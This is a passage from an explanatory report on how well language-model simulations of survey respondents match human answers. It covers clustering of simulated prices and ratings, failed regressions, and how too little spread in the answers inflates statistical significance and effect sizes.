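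When Choi and colleagues inserted the real answers, Qwen's prices became much more concentrated, but its exact-match accuracy rose from 9.78 to 33.74 percent for the exhibition and from 4.28 to 24.16 percent for the concert. They interpret this as real answers improving the predictions while reducing their diversity.

A less flattering explanation for the exhibition result is that a model can match many participants by naming one common price for everyone. In a later test with a different prompt, Qwen named the same price for all 409 people who would attend. The price regression could not run because the answers did not vary, but accuracy was 33.99 percent (139 people), so about a third of the real participants had named that price. It was probably 5,000 won, judging by a run with a similar prompt in which nearly all the answers were the same. No combination of model and prompt in the study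 did better on exhibition prices.

In the human-guided condition, Qwen predicted 138 people's answers correctly (33.74 percent), one fewer than if it had given everyone the most popular amount. Most of the improvement could therefore come from finding that amount, without predicting who would pay more or less. A museum would find the amount useful, but would need the rest of the distribution to predict its income.

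The evidence for the bunching is a little unclear. Choi and colleagues cite charts whose captions belong to other prompts. The exhibition regression also shows a larger unexplained spread in Qwen's prices after the real answers were added. A few extremely low prices or an unstable regression could produce this, but the paper does not list the prices, so it is hard to tell whether either did.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two ways to interpret a language model's answers. The model may stand for one representative person, who gives the most common human answer, or for the whole population, with each answer a random draw from it. Qwen with real answers inserted looks much more like the representative person, even though every prompt described a different person.

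A model of this kind can do well on some tests of individual prediction. Luttmer and Schwartzstein asked the newer GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, and found that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict which lives people tend to prefer, but a model that always picked the popular option would also pass the test. If 70 percent of people prefer one life, the popular choice matches a random person's choice 70 percent of the time, while two random people agree only 58 percent of the time.

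### How the study compared groups

At the group level, Choi and colleagues compared the regression coefficients from the human and simulated answers with three scores:

sign agreement = coefficients with the same sign in both regressions ÷ all coefficients

significance agreement = coefficients that are significant in both regressions or in neither ÷ all coefficients

Jaccard index = coefficients that are significant in both regressions ÷ coefficients that are significant in at least one

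A coefficient is significant here if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the true value is zero. In an invented example with ten coefficients, suppose that income and education are significant for people, and income and age for the model. Significance agreement is 0.8 because the results match for eight of the ten coefficients, all except education and age. The Jaccard index leaves out the seven coefficients that are significant in neither regression. Of the other three, only income is significant in both, so the index is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

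### The Heckman regression

Only people who agree to attend name a price, and the regression has to account for this. These people differ from the rest, often in ways that the survey doesn't record. A man with no interest in classical music might agree to attend the recital because his sister is a pianist, and might pay generously for the same reason. With people like him in the data, a simple regression on prices would underestimate how much interest in music affects what people pay.

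The economist James Heckman developed a two-step method for this problem in the 1970s. The first step uses everybody's answers to estimate how likely each person was to say yes:

probability of yes = Φ(s), where s = γ₀ + γ₁ × income + γ₂ × attitude + …

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score s into a probability between 0 and 1. The second step uses only the people who said yes and explains the logarithm of their price:

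log price = β₀ + β₁ × income + β₂ × attitude + … + δ × λ + error

The extra term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the normal curve at s divided by Φ(s). It is large for people who said yes even though their persona made that unlikely. λ is about 0.80 for a person with a 50 percent chance of saying yes and about 0.11 for a person with a 95 percent chance. The man with the pianist sister would have a high λ, so the regression could attribute some of his generosity to the unrecorded reason he came.

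Choi and colleagues included education, income, marital status, sex, arts attendance, attitudes, quiz scores and arts education in the first step. The second step added how strongly people feel moral obligations and how much others influence them. The method works best when at least one variable affects whether people go but not what they pay, because otherwise λ is hard to separate from the other variables. The paper's formulas contain no such variable, but the printed price regressions omit sex and the respondent's own education, which may have filled this role.

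### One refusal was too few

The first step compares people who say yes with people who say no, but LLaMA produced only one no among 522 people. Almost any unusual combination of that person's traits could explain the refusal. If some combination separates the person perfectly from the other 521, increasing the coefficients always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate.

The second step then also fails. When nearly everyone is almost certain to say yes, their λ values are all close to zero. At the overall rate of 521 in 522, λ is about 0.006. The regression can then give λ an enormous coefficient without changing the predicted prices much, as long as the other coefficients compensate, which they can do because λ is calculated from mostly the same persona items that the regression uses.

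The standard error of a coefficient measures how uncertain it is. Eight of LLaMA's eleven slopes had standard errors above 20,000, and the smallest was 7,366, while Qwen's standard errors were between 0.01 and 0.03 in the same condition. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a standard error of even 10 would mean that the price could be thousands of times higher or lower. Every LLaMA slope had a p-value of 1.00, so the regression found no evidence of any effect.

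Under the paper's rules, a regression needs at least ten people in each group, so this one should not have been scored. There was hardly any selection to correct for, and an ordinary regression on the 521 prices might have found sensible patterns, so the failure doesn't show that LLaMA's prices were meaningless.

### A failed regression can score 0.83

Choi and colleagues still scored it, and the last two rows below are derived from their figures. All the sign and significance scores are consistent with a total of 29 coefficients. LLaMA had no significant coefficients in the sequential condition, so its significance agreement of 0.83, or 24 out of 29, implies that five coefficients were significant in the human data.

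| | GPT-4o, sequential | LLaMA, sequential | Qwen, sequential | GPT-4o, human-guided | LLaMA, human-guided | Qwen, human-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Significance agreement | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Human results found, out of 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
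| Extra significant results | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

LLaMA scores 0.83 on significance agreement even though its regression failed and found no significant coefficients, because most coefficients weren't significant for people either. Qwen's regression worked and found three of the five significant human results, but it scores only 0.72 because it also found six that weren't significant for people. A researcher who relied on significance agreement would therefore prefer LLaMA's failed regression. The Jaccard index reveals the problem, since LLaMA scores 0.00 on it.

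LLaMA's sign agreement of 0.55 is close to chance, since guessing every sign at random would score 0.50 on average. A tiny coefficient that happens to have the right sign also counts as much in this score as a large one.

The sequential results give little support to Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the models show reasonable tendencies at the group level. GPT-4o agreed with the human regression on the significance of 25 coefficients, one more than a regression with no significant coefficients would, and Qwen agreed on 21. GPT-4o's Jaccard index of 0.43 is better evidence, but it is based on just three coefficients that were significant in both regressions.

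### The human answers did some of the models' work

The human-guided scores are higher, but in this condition only the prices in the second step come from the models. The first step is the same regression on real people's answers each time, so all three models have identical fit statistics for that step and the same numbers of yeses and noes (409 and 113 for the exhibition, 327 and 195 for the concert). Choi and colleagues nevertheless take LLaMA's sign agreement of 0.86 as evidence that it is good at identifying the direction of each influence.

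LLaMA's regression recovered because real people had supplied the missing refusals. Its Jaccard index rose from 0.00 to 0.57, but this increase doesn't show whether LLaMA had become better at predicting who would refuse.

The prices still contain some information. For the concert, GPT-4o and LLaMA both named prices about 14 percent higher for each extra point on the five-point scale of moral obligation, which is plausible under pay-what-you-want pricing. Qwen's prices showed no significant relationship with any persona item for either event. The only significant terms in its printed regressions are the intercepts, so the one result it shares with people is probably an intercept, which doesn't measure differences between personas.

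Errors in the appendix make it hard to check much more. For the sequential condition, LLaMA's and Qwen's regressions are the same for the exhibition and the concert apart from a few apparent typing errors, so at least one regression is missing for each of these models. GPT-4o's coefficients differ between the events, but the summary statistics below them are the same. Choi and colleagues also leave out the coefficients of the human regression, so readers can't see which five results the models were supposed to find. The near-constant yeses are better supported, because LLaMA's counts exactly match its accuracy on both events.

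### Life stories and examples did not help

Choi and colleagues used the human-guided condition to compare ways of presenting the personas because it had given better results. They had GPT-4o turn each person's 65 answers into an autobiographical essay of about 5,000 tokens. With the essay instead of the list of answers, the share of people whom GPT-4o predicted in full fell from 4.02 percent (21 people) to 0.19 percent (1 person), and Qwen's share fell from 4.41 percent (23 people) to 1.34 percent (7 people).

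Accuracy on the separate questions changed much less. GPT-4o matched 15.65 percent of exhibition prices with the list and 16.38 percent with the essay. The essays may have been a poor test of the format, because the published instructions were to write the story of a woman's relationship with art, and nearly half of the participants were men. The result still agrees with the noodle study, in which structured lists also matched human answers better than prose.

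They also tried asking the models to reason before answering, adding relevant retrieved information to the prompt, and showing the models the answers of three similar people. None of these methods helped consistently. The number of people GPT-4o predicted fully correctly fell from 21 to 13 with reasoning and to 9 with the three examples. LLaMA's number rose from 5 to 10 with retrieval.

The Jaccard index varied even more. With list personas, LLaMA scored 0.57 with the basic prompt, 0.80 with reasoning, 0.20 with retrieval and 0.50 with examples. Because people had only five significant results, gaining or losing one or two changes the index a lot. A score this unstable, from three models released by early 2025, cannot support Choi and colleagues' general claim that low values reveal built-in limits of current model architectures, and LLaMA's 0.80 counts against it.

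## Why simulated answers cluster on a few values

Qwen gave the same museum price for 409 different personas, which is an extreme case of a common pattern. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 recent simulation studies. Fewer than half checked how much the simulated answers varied, and most of those found less variation than among people.

### Measuring the clustering

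Suppose ten people name the most they would pay for a lunch box, and two models each answer for ten personas:

- People: $10, $12, $15, $15, $18, $20, $20, $24, $30, $36
- Model A: $15 once, $20 eight times, $25 once
- Model B: $12 five times, $28 five times

All three sets average $20.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $7.68 | $2.24 | $8.00 |
| SD ratio | 1 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
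| Share on the most common price | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Distinct prices | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy | 2.03 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of prices | 7.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The last two rows use the share p of answers at each price:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

effective number = e^entropy

The effective number is how many equally common prices would produce the same entropy as the model's answers. Model B uses two prices equally often, so its effective number is 2.

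Model B has an almost perfect SD ratio even though it gives only two prices, so the ratio alone can miss clustering. The counts, however, can make nearly identical answers look varied. If Model A's eight answers of $20 became eight different prices between $19.96 and $20.03, its effective number would rise to 10, but its spread would hardly change. Researchers should therefore round prices before counting them. They should also compare samples of equal size, because more answers usually produce more distinct prices.

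*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 598 people who had rated on a six-point scale how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. The effective number of points used was 4.9 for Americans and 2.8 for the models playing Americans. For Mexico and Chile, it was about 5.3 for people and about 3.3 for the models. However, the researchers asked each model the same question 190 times with one persona per country, so they compared repeated answers from one described person with answers from many different people.

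### How much of the error is a wrong spread

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, compared errors in the average of simulated answers with errors in their spread. They ran nine experiments on 11 models from 2024 or earlier, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-72B, LLaMA-70B and GPT-4. The experiments came from operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, supply and queues. The human answers came from a large replication project published in 2023.

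In one experiment, participants order stock for a product that costs 3 francs, sells for 12 and faces demand of between 1 and 300 units. The most profitable order is 225 units, but people typically order less, and nearly every model did the same. Human orders were spread over a wide range, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen-72B, LLaMA-70B and GPT-4 clustered on a few values. Researchers who compared only the average orders would conclude that the models had replicated the human result.

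Zhang and colleagues measured the two kinds of error as follows:

mean mismatch = |simulated average − human average|

dispersion mismatch = |simulated standard deviation − human standard deviation|

For LLaMA-70B, they attribute more than 70 percent of the Wasserstein distance to differences in spread in four of the nine experiments: this stock-ordering task, a four-firm supply chain, an auction in which sellers set a minimum price, and a forecasting task. Differences in the average contributed more in two experiments, and the other three were mixed.

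These percentages are only a rough guide, because the two mismatches do not add up to the Wasserstein distance. Model A above has a mean mismatch of $0 and a dispersion mismatch of $5.44, but a Wasserstein distance of $5.00, so the dispersion mismatch would account for 109 percent of the distance.

The experiment closest to consumer research is one of the two in which error in the average dominated. Participants see the wait time and decide whether to buy a product of uncertain quality. Because the answer is yes or no, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the simulated and human purchase shares, and a wrong spread can't appear as a separate error. Clustering is therefore mainly a problem for prices, quantities and ratings. In purchase decisions, it appears as a share too close to 0 or 100 percent.

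### Asking for one answer at a time

The simplest explanation for clustering is that a model asked for one answer gives the most likely one. At temperature 0, it does this by design.

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulating individuals with simulating a whole population at once. It used 12 real studies in which 3,431 people saw a web page, app screen or diagram and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. GPT-4.1 either answered as one persona at a time or read a description of the whole sample and estimated how many people would click on each element.

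| | Elements clicked per task | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.00 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, whole population at once | 5.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, one persona at a time | 1.16 | 0.02 |

Normalized entropy is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means everyone clicked the same element. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a platform for research with real users, and are openly skeptical of simulated participants. Their results still show that GPT-4.1 can describe much more variety than it produces when answering for one person at a time.

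The temperature was 1, so the software drew each click from the model's own probabilities instead of simply taking the most likely answer. The model must have put almost all of the probability on one element for nearly every persona.

### Post-training

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give preferred answers. A base model has learned from many writers who disagree, so post-training could be what concentrates the model's probabilities on one answer.

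In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested this on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions in 12 countries. Each persona described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, religion, trust in other people and general values. Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe, always at temperature 0. The last row adds training on the survey's own answers.

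| Stage | Exact matches | SD ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preferred-answers model, then survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

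Instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and responses, halved the spread of the answers but barely improved accuracy. The later training stages changed little. The base model's answers were 22 percent too spread out, but their distribution was still the closest to that of real consumers among all the models tested, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52.

This is the best evidence that post-training causes clustering, but some of the drop could come from a difference in prompts. The base model can't be used in a chat format, so it received the persona and question as plain text to continue, while the other versions received a chat prompt.

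An experiment with different models did not find that post-training narrows the spread of answers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) ran 360 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Instruction-tuned models contributed more than base models in the first round, but their contributions were just as spread out. Post-training may therefore narrow opinions more than choices in a game, or its effect may depend on the post-training method.

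*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) is also cautious about what causes the clustering. It cites Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 nuanced social-science questions and found almost no variation in its answers. They called this a "correct answer" effect. Their result shows that a post-trained model can give very uniform answers, but it doesn't show that post-training caused the uniformity.

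### Training on survey answers

Training a model on real survey answers can make its answers more accurate but less varied. Ziaei trained two models on 15 of the survey's questions and tested them on the other six. The Tulu model's accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, while its SD ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria, the ratio was only 0.11.

The fine-tuned model's distributions were still closer to the human ones overall, because its answers had shifted toward the part of the scale where people's answers fall. The Wasserstein distance dropped from 0.69 to 0.55. A researcher who wants the average could reasonably prefer the fine-tuned model.

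The clearest failure was on the question of whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, which respondents rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The fine-tuned Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 people in the 11 countries where the question was asked. The answers from GPT-4o, which had no survey training, did not vary either. Human respondents in Kenya, by contrast, gave an average answer of 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95.

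Ziaei's explanation is that the models have learned the socially desirable answer. But 79 percent of the respondents also answered 1, so a model that always gave the most likely answer could produce the same result without having learned which answer is socially desirable. GPT-4o's answers to this question varied more when Ziaei asked it for the probability of each answer and sampled from those probabilities, which raised its SD ratio from 0 to 1.02.

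Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for giving answers that were common among people in the same country. This lowered its SD ratio from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward was meant to reflect the human distribution, but a model maximizes it by always giving the most common answer. For example, if 60 percent of people choose 3 and 40 percent choose 4, an answer of 3 earns 1 point and an answer of 4 earns 0.67. A model that copies the human split then averages 0.87 points, while one that always answers 3 averages 1.

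### Thin personas

Personas may also leave out most of what makes people answer differently. The spread of a set of answers has two parts:

variance of all answers = variance between persona averages + average variance within a persona

The second part is the variation that remains among people who fit the same description. Ziaei estimated both parts by grouping the survey's respondents by identical personas, with ages rounded to the decade. If a simulation gave each persona the average answer of the people who fit it, its SD ratio would be only about 0.31, which means these personas account for roughly a tenth of the variance in human answers.

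This calculation uses human data, so it holds for any model. But it cannot fully explain the result for Nigeria, where the fine-tuned model's ratio was 0.11 although the personas could have supported 0.31. In the five Western countries the ratio was 0.70 to 0.87, about twice what the personas could support. Since the temperature was 0, the extra spread must come from the model exaggerating differences between personas.

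Choosing the most likely answer can exaggerate some differences and erase others. If 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of another prefer brand A to brand B, a model that always gives the most likely answer assigns A to everyone in the first group and B to everyone in the second. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports a similar pattern across three model families and three surveys. Party identification explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated opinions as in human ones, and simulated members of the same party were more alike than real ones.

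Ziaei also blames the training objective, arguing that it pushes a model towards the average answer for each persona. That would be true of a model trained to minimize squared errors, but language models are normally trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution of answers. The spread disappears when the software takes a single answer from that distribution.

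Adding useful detail to a persona is hard because the detail has to bear on the question being asked. Ahn and colleagues measured the sources of variation in repeated survey answers, after removing the average for each question. People's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower on everything explained only 6 percent of the variation, while their lasting reactions to particular questions explained 55 percent. General facts about someone may therefore not help a model answer as that person would about the price of a lunch box.

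Kuric and colleagues tested whether detail matters by removing the description of the sample from their population prompts, and the simulated clicks did not change significantly. In the pay-what-you-want study, answers clustered even with 65-item personas. Personas with little detail limit how much realistic variety a simulation can have, but there is little sign that adding detail is enough to produce it.

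### Round numbers and numbers from the question

When the answer is a number, models often choose one that is round or easy to derive from the prompt. For example, in a well-known guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Wu and colleagues show that GPT-4's guesses peak at 33, 50 and 66. Human guesses have peaks there too, but people choose the numbers in between much more often than GPT-4 does.

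In Teo's version, the largest Qwen model answered 44.44 at every temperature. This equals 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, which uses only the two numbers in the rules. Other sizes of Qwen mostly gave one or two values, often near 50, 33 or 22, the numbers a player reaches by starting at the midpoint and repeatedly multiplying by two-thirds.

The stock-ordering experiment has a similar pattern. For a less profitable product, the best order was 75 units, but LLaMA-70B, Qwen-72B, Qwen-32B and GPT-3.5 ordered between 144 and 150 on average, close to the average demand of 150.5. People also order too close to average demand, so this may be partly a human habit that the models have learned.

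For prices, the idea is still a conjecture, because the pay-what-you-want study showed every model the regular price and none of these experiments varied a quoted price to see whether the answers followed it. An easy test would be to give the same personas the same lunch box with a regular price of $24 or $27 and see whether the most common answer changes.

### Written reasoning

In the noodle study, prompts that asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering gave worse results. Moon and colleagues suggested that the model might settle on one justification and repeat it. But when Zhang and colleagues told LLaMA-70B to explain its thinking before each decision, its answers at temperature 1 moved closer to the human distribution in 17 of the 24 comparisons they list.

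The improvement came mainly from better averages. In a task about ordering goods for a shop, the average order under one payment scheme rose from 7.9 to 9.5 units, closer to the human average. The spread improved only in some experiments. The paper's text lists the forecasting task among the failures, but its appendix shows a smaller distance with reasoning at every temperature.

To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues had another model score the written reasoning for "freezing", their term for citing uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same decision. More freezing often went with too little spread in the answers. People in the same experiments kept adjusting their decisions after good or bad results. The link between freezing and low spread fits the idea that reasoning commits a model to one course, but it is only a correlation, and the reasoning a model writes may not be what determines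 its answer.

Kuric and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's clicks with built-in reasoning off to its clicks with reasoning set to medium, and found no significant difference. Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that reasoning makes answers more uniform.

### Why a higher temperature does not add different people

Raising the temperature can spread out the answers, but only by adding randomness within each persona. Human answers vary largely because people differ from one another.

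For the lunch box, the human prices have a variance of 59 and Model A's have a variance of 5, in squared dollars. If random variation supplied the missing 54, the SD ratio would be 1, but more than nine-tenths of the variance would be noise. A persona on a tight budget would be almost as likely to offer $36 as a wealthy one, so the company would see a realistic range of prices but learn almost nothing about who would pay them.

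Some noise is realistic because people also change their answers between surveys, but 90 percent is far more than the roughly 39 percent in Ahn and colleagues' data.

Raising the temperature often hardly changes the answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99.9 percent and another 0.1 percent, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the second answer's probability to only about 3 percent. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gives this explanation for ratings that stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. At temperature 1, some versions of the question produced the same rating every time.

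Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on the two models trained with pairs of survey answers. This changed 3.7 percent of the Tulu model's answers and raised its SD ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, it changed 7.1 percent of the answers and raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.65. The Wasserstein distance barely changed for either model. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen-32B at temperatures up to 4, trying 144 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings. The distance from human answers generally fell as the temperature rose. In the auction with ten bidders, it fell from 23.6 at a temperature of 0.5 to 16.0 at a temperature of 4, using the best other settings at each temperature. In the supply chain with shared information, however, the distance rose from 9 to 135. The model also produced more unusable answers at higher temperatures, often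 many more above 1.5, and the researchers excluded runs that still failed after three attempts. LLaMA-70B gave some auction prices so large at a temperature of only 1.5 that one distance reached 6 × 10²⁰.

Even where the distance fell, the model may not have become more realistic, because random numbers also scored better than the simulated coffee buyers on Wasserstein distance. The best settings differed between experiments, so a company would need human answers to find them.

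Other experiments measured whether the extra variety resembled people's, with poor results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised each model to the highest temperature at which it still wrote coherently. Most models' answers became no more varied. Qwen 3's answers became more varied but reproduced fewer of the human differences between emotions and cultures. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured correlations between answers to one questionnaire and answers to another. In all three models tested, these correlations moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above its default.

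Teo's experiment most clearly separates variation around one typical choice from differences between types of player, because all the simulated players in a run were identical. Higher temperatures spread out their first-round contributions around a single typical choice, but no temperature produced the distinct types found among human players, such as those who give nothing and those who match what others give.

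Kuric and colleagues found no difference in clicks between temperatures of 0.2 and 1, but they used population prompts, in which the model writes the counts for everybody in a single response. They therefore did not test how temperature affects answers when the model simulates each person separately.

### Whether more capable models are more uniform

A more capable model could give more varied answers because it represents personas more accurately, or less varied answers because it assigns a higher probability to the best answer. The evidence doesn't consistently favor either possibility.

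Among the models that Ziaei tested without survey training, GPT-4o had an SD ratio of 0.58, Claude Opus 4 had 0.60 and the newer GPT-5.4-mini had 0.65. The small Qwen 3.5 9B had 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.87, but these two were also the least accurate, at 38 and 43 percent. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 percent, so some of the two models' extra spread was probably error. Most of these ratios are uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, which is too much to rank models that are this close.

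Within a single model family, larger models don't consistently give more varied answers. In Teo's shared-pot game, larger Qwen models made slightly more varied first-round contributions, but in the guessing game, the largest Qwen model always answered 44.44.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were generally closer to human distributions, but their distance measure combines differences in the average with differences in the spread. There were also large exceptions. For the more profitable product in the stock-ordering task, GPT-4's distance from the human distribution was 85, compared with 49 for GPT-3.5, and LLaMA-70B's was 35, compared with 28 for the much smaller LLaMA-8B.

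Whether one model's answers vary more than another's can depend on what the models are asked to produce. In the study by Kuric and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks more widely than GPT-4.1, with a normalized entropy of 0.54 compared with 0.43, and came closer to the human 0.61. But its written comments were more alike than GPT-4.1's. On a scale of how much comments differ in meaning, people scored 0.76, GPT-4.1 0.70 and GPT-5.2 0.64.

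## When answers are too uniform for statistical inference

Clustering causes the most serious problems when researchers go beyond averages and test, for example, whether a new lid raises willingness to pay or whether wealthier people pay more. Such a test compares a difference or trend with the variation around it. As that variation shrinks, the test first overstates the strength of the evidence and eventually can't be calculated.

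### Every answer the same

Suppose all 300 personas say they would buy the lunch box. The correlation between income and buying is then undefined, but a regression does return a number:

slope = covariance of income and answers ÷ variance of income

When the model gives every persona the same answer, the slopes on income and every other persona item are exactly zero, because the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. The standard errors are also zero, so each t statistic is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The zero slopes result from the identical answers, so they aren't evidence that income doesn't matter to buyers.

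Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 psychology experiments on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each at temperature 1. In six of them, they could not do the planned analysis because at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer to a question it depended on. In one of the six, participants say whether they would go to a more distant store for a fixed discount on either a cheap or an expensive item. Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated these experiments with people, found that they were more willing to make the trip for the cheap item. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a movie star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, whether the prize was certain or had only a 1 percent chance.

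The explanatory variable can lack variation too. In an experiment on politics and moral views, the model's self-reported political orientation was maximally conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and moderate in the other four. With no liberals, the experiment could not make its planned comparison between liberals and conservatives. Researchers can prevent this for traits they assign in the persona, but not for those the model reports, such as past purchases.

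### One dissenting answer

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use a logistic regression, which relates persona items to the logarithm of the odds of an answer. Suppose 150 personas have children and 150 do not, and just one of the 300, a parent, refuses to buy. The odds of refusing are 1 to 149 among parents and 0 to 150 among the others. With children as the only persona item, its coefficient is:

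coefficient = ln[(1 ÷ 149) ÷ (0 ÷ 150)]

The best-fitting coefficient is infinite. The software keeps increasing the coefficient until the fit hardly improves, and it may then print a value of about 20 with a standard error in the thousands. Statisticians call this problem separation. It always occurs for a yes-or-no trait when the data contain only one refusal, because one of the two groups then has no refusals. The LLaMA museum regression probably failed in the same way.

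Penalized regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero, would produce a finite estimate here, but it would depend heavily on the size of the penalty. An exact test of the same data gives a p-value of 1. The groups are the same size, so if parents and non-parents were equally likely to refuse, the one refuser was as likely to be in either group. The answers therefore contain no evidence that parents are different.

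### A little variation

When answers vary a little, the software runs normally and the output looks fine, which makes this case more dangerous. Suppose a company shows the lunch box with a plain lid to 50 people and with a leakproof lid to another 50. The average WTP is $20 for the first and $22 for the second. The simulation has the same two averages but a quarter of the human spread. The test statistic is:

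t = difference ÷ [standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)]

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average WTP | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Standard deviation in each group | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Standard error of the difference | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| t statistic | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| p-value | 0.21 | below 0.00001 |
| Smallest significant difference | $3.17 | $0.79 |

The company couldn't tell from people's answers whether the lid matters, but the simulated answers would make it almost certain that it does, even though both sets of answers have the same averages. With 1,000 simulated answers for each lid instead of 50, a difference of 18 cents would be statistically significant.

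The t statistic grows only when the spread shrinks proportionally more than the difference does. If the simulated difference had also shrunk by three quarters, from $2 to 50 cents, t would still be 1.25. But models often preserve or exaggerate differences between conditions while compressing the spread within each condition.

Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the lunch-box example, d is 0.25 for people and 1.00 for the simulation. The gap can be far larger in real experiments. In one that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu could analyze, participants judged how generous a gift is. People find a gift that is expensive for its kind, such as a high-end scarf, more generous than a more expensive gift that is cheap for its kind, such as a low-end coat. The d for this effect was 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2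 and 9.25 for GPT-3.5.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, ran the same 14 experiments on GPT-4o from 2024 and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effects larger than 4.0, the largest being 21.6, while no human effect exceeded 2.50. Temperature is a software setting unrelated to consumers, but raising it usually shrank the simulated effects, and in three cases changing it turned a significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction.

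### Half the spread in a political survey

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) worked out how too little spread in the answers would affect a real research project. In 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas that matched 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study. As each persona, the model rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were fairly close to the human ones.

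Bisbee and colleagues then calculated how many people a new survey would need to show that partisans' feelings toward the two parties had moved further apart since 2012. In the human data, the gap between ratings of a person's own party and the other party had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's answers, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need 129 people based on the human data but only 16 based on ChatGPT's answers.

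The narrow spread contributes more to this error, since it alone divides the calculated sample size by about 3.8, while the exaggerated change divides it by about 2.6. A researcher who trusted ChatGPT and surveyed 16 real people would detect the real change only about 15 percent of the time.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran 22 regressions of the ratings on the persona items. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones. Of those, 32 percent, or about 15 percent of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. With thousands of respondents, even small differences can be significant, so the sign reversals are more worrying than the 48 percent. Too little spread cannot explain the reversed signs. Compressing all answers evenly would shrink every coefficient without changing its sign, so ChatGPT must also have gotten some of the relationships wrong.

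The coefficients for political ideology matched best. Those for party were too strong, and those for traits such as age, gender and income matched much less well. That is a problem for companies, which often divide their markets by these traits. However, feelings about Democrats and Muslims may depend on age and income quite differently from feelings about products such as lunch boxes.

ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which had an SD ratio of 0.51 on the party gap, is long out of date, but newer models have done only somewhat better on other questions. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a ratio of 0.65 in Ziaei's tests.

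### Significant results where people showed none

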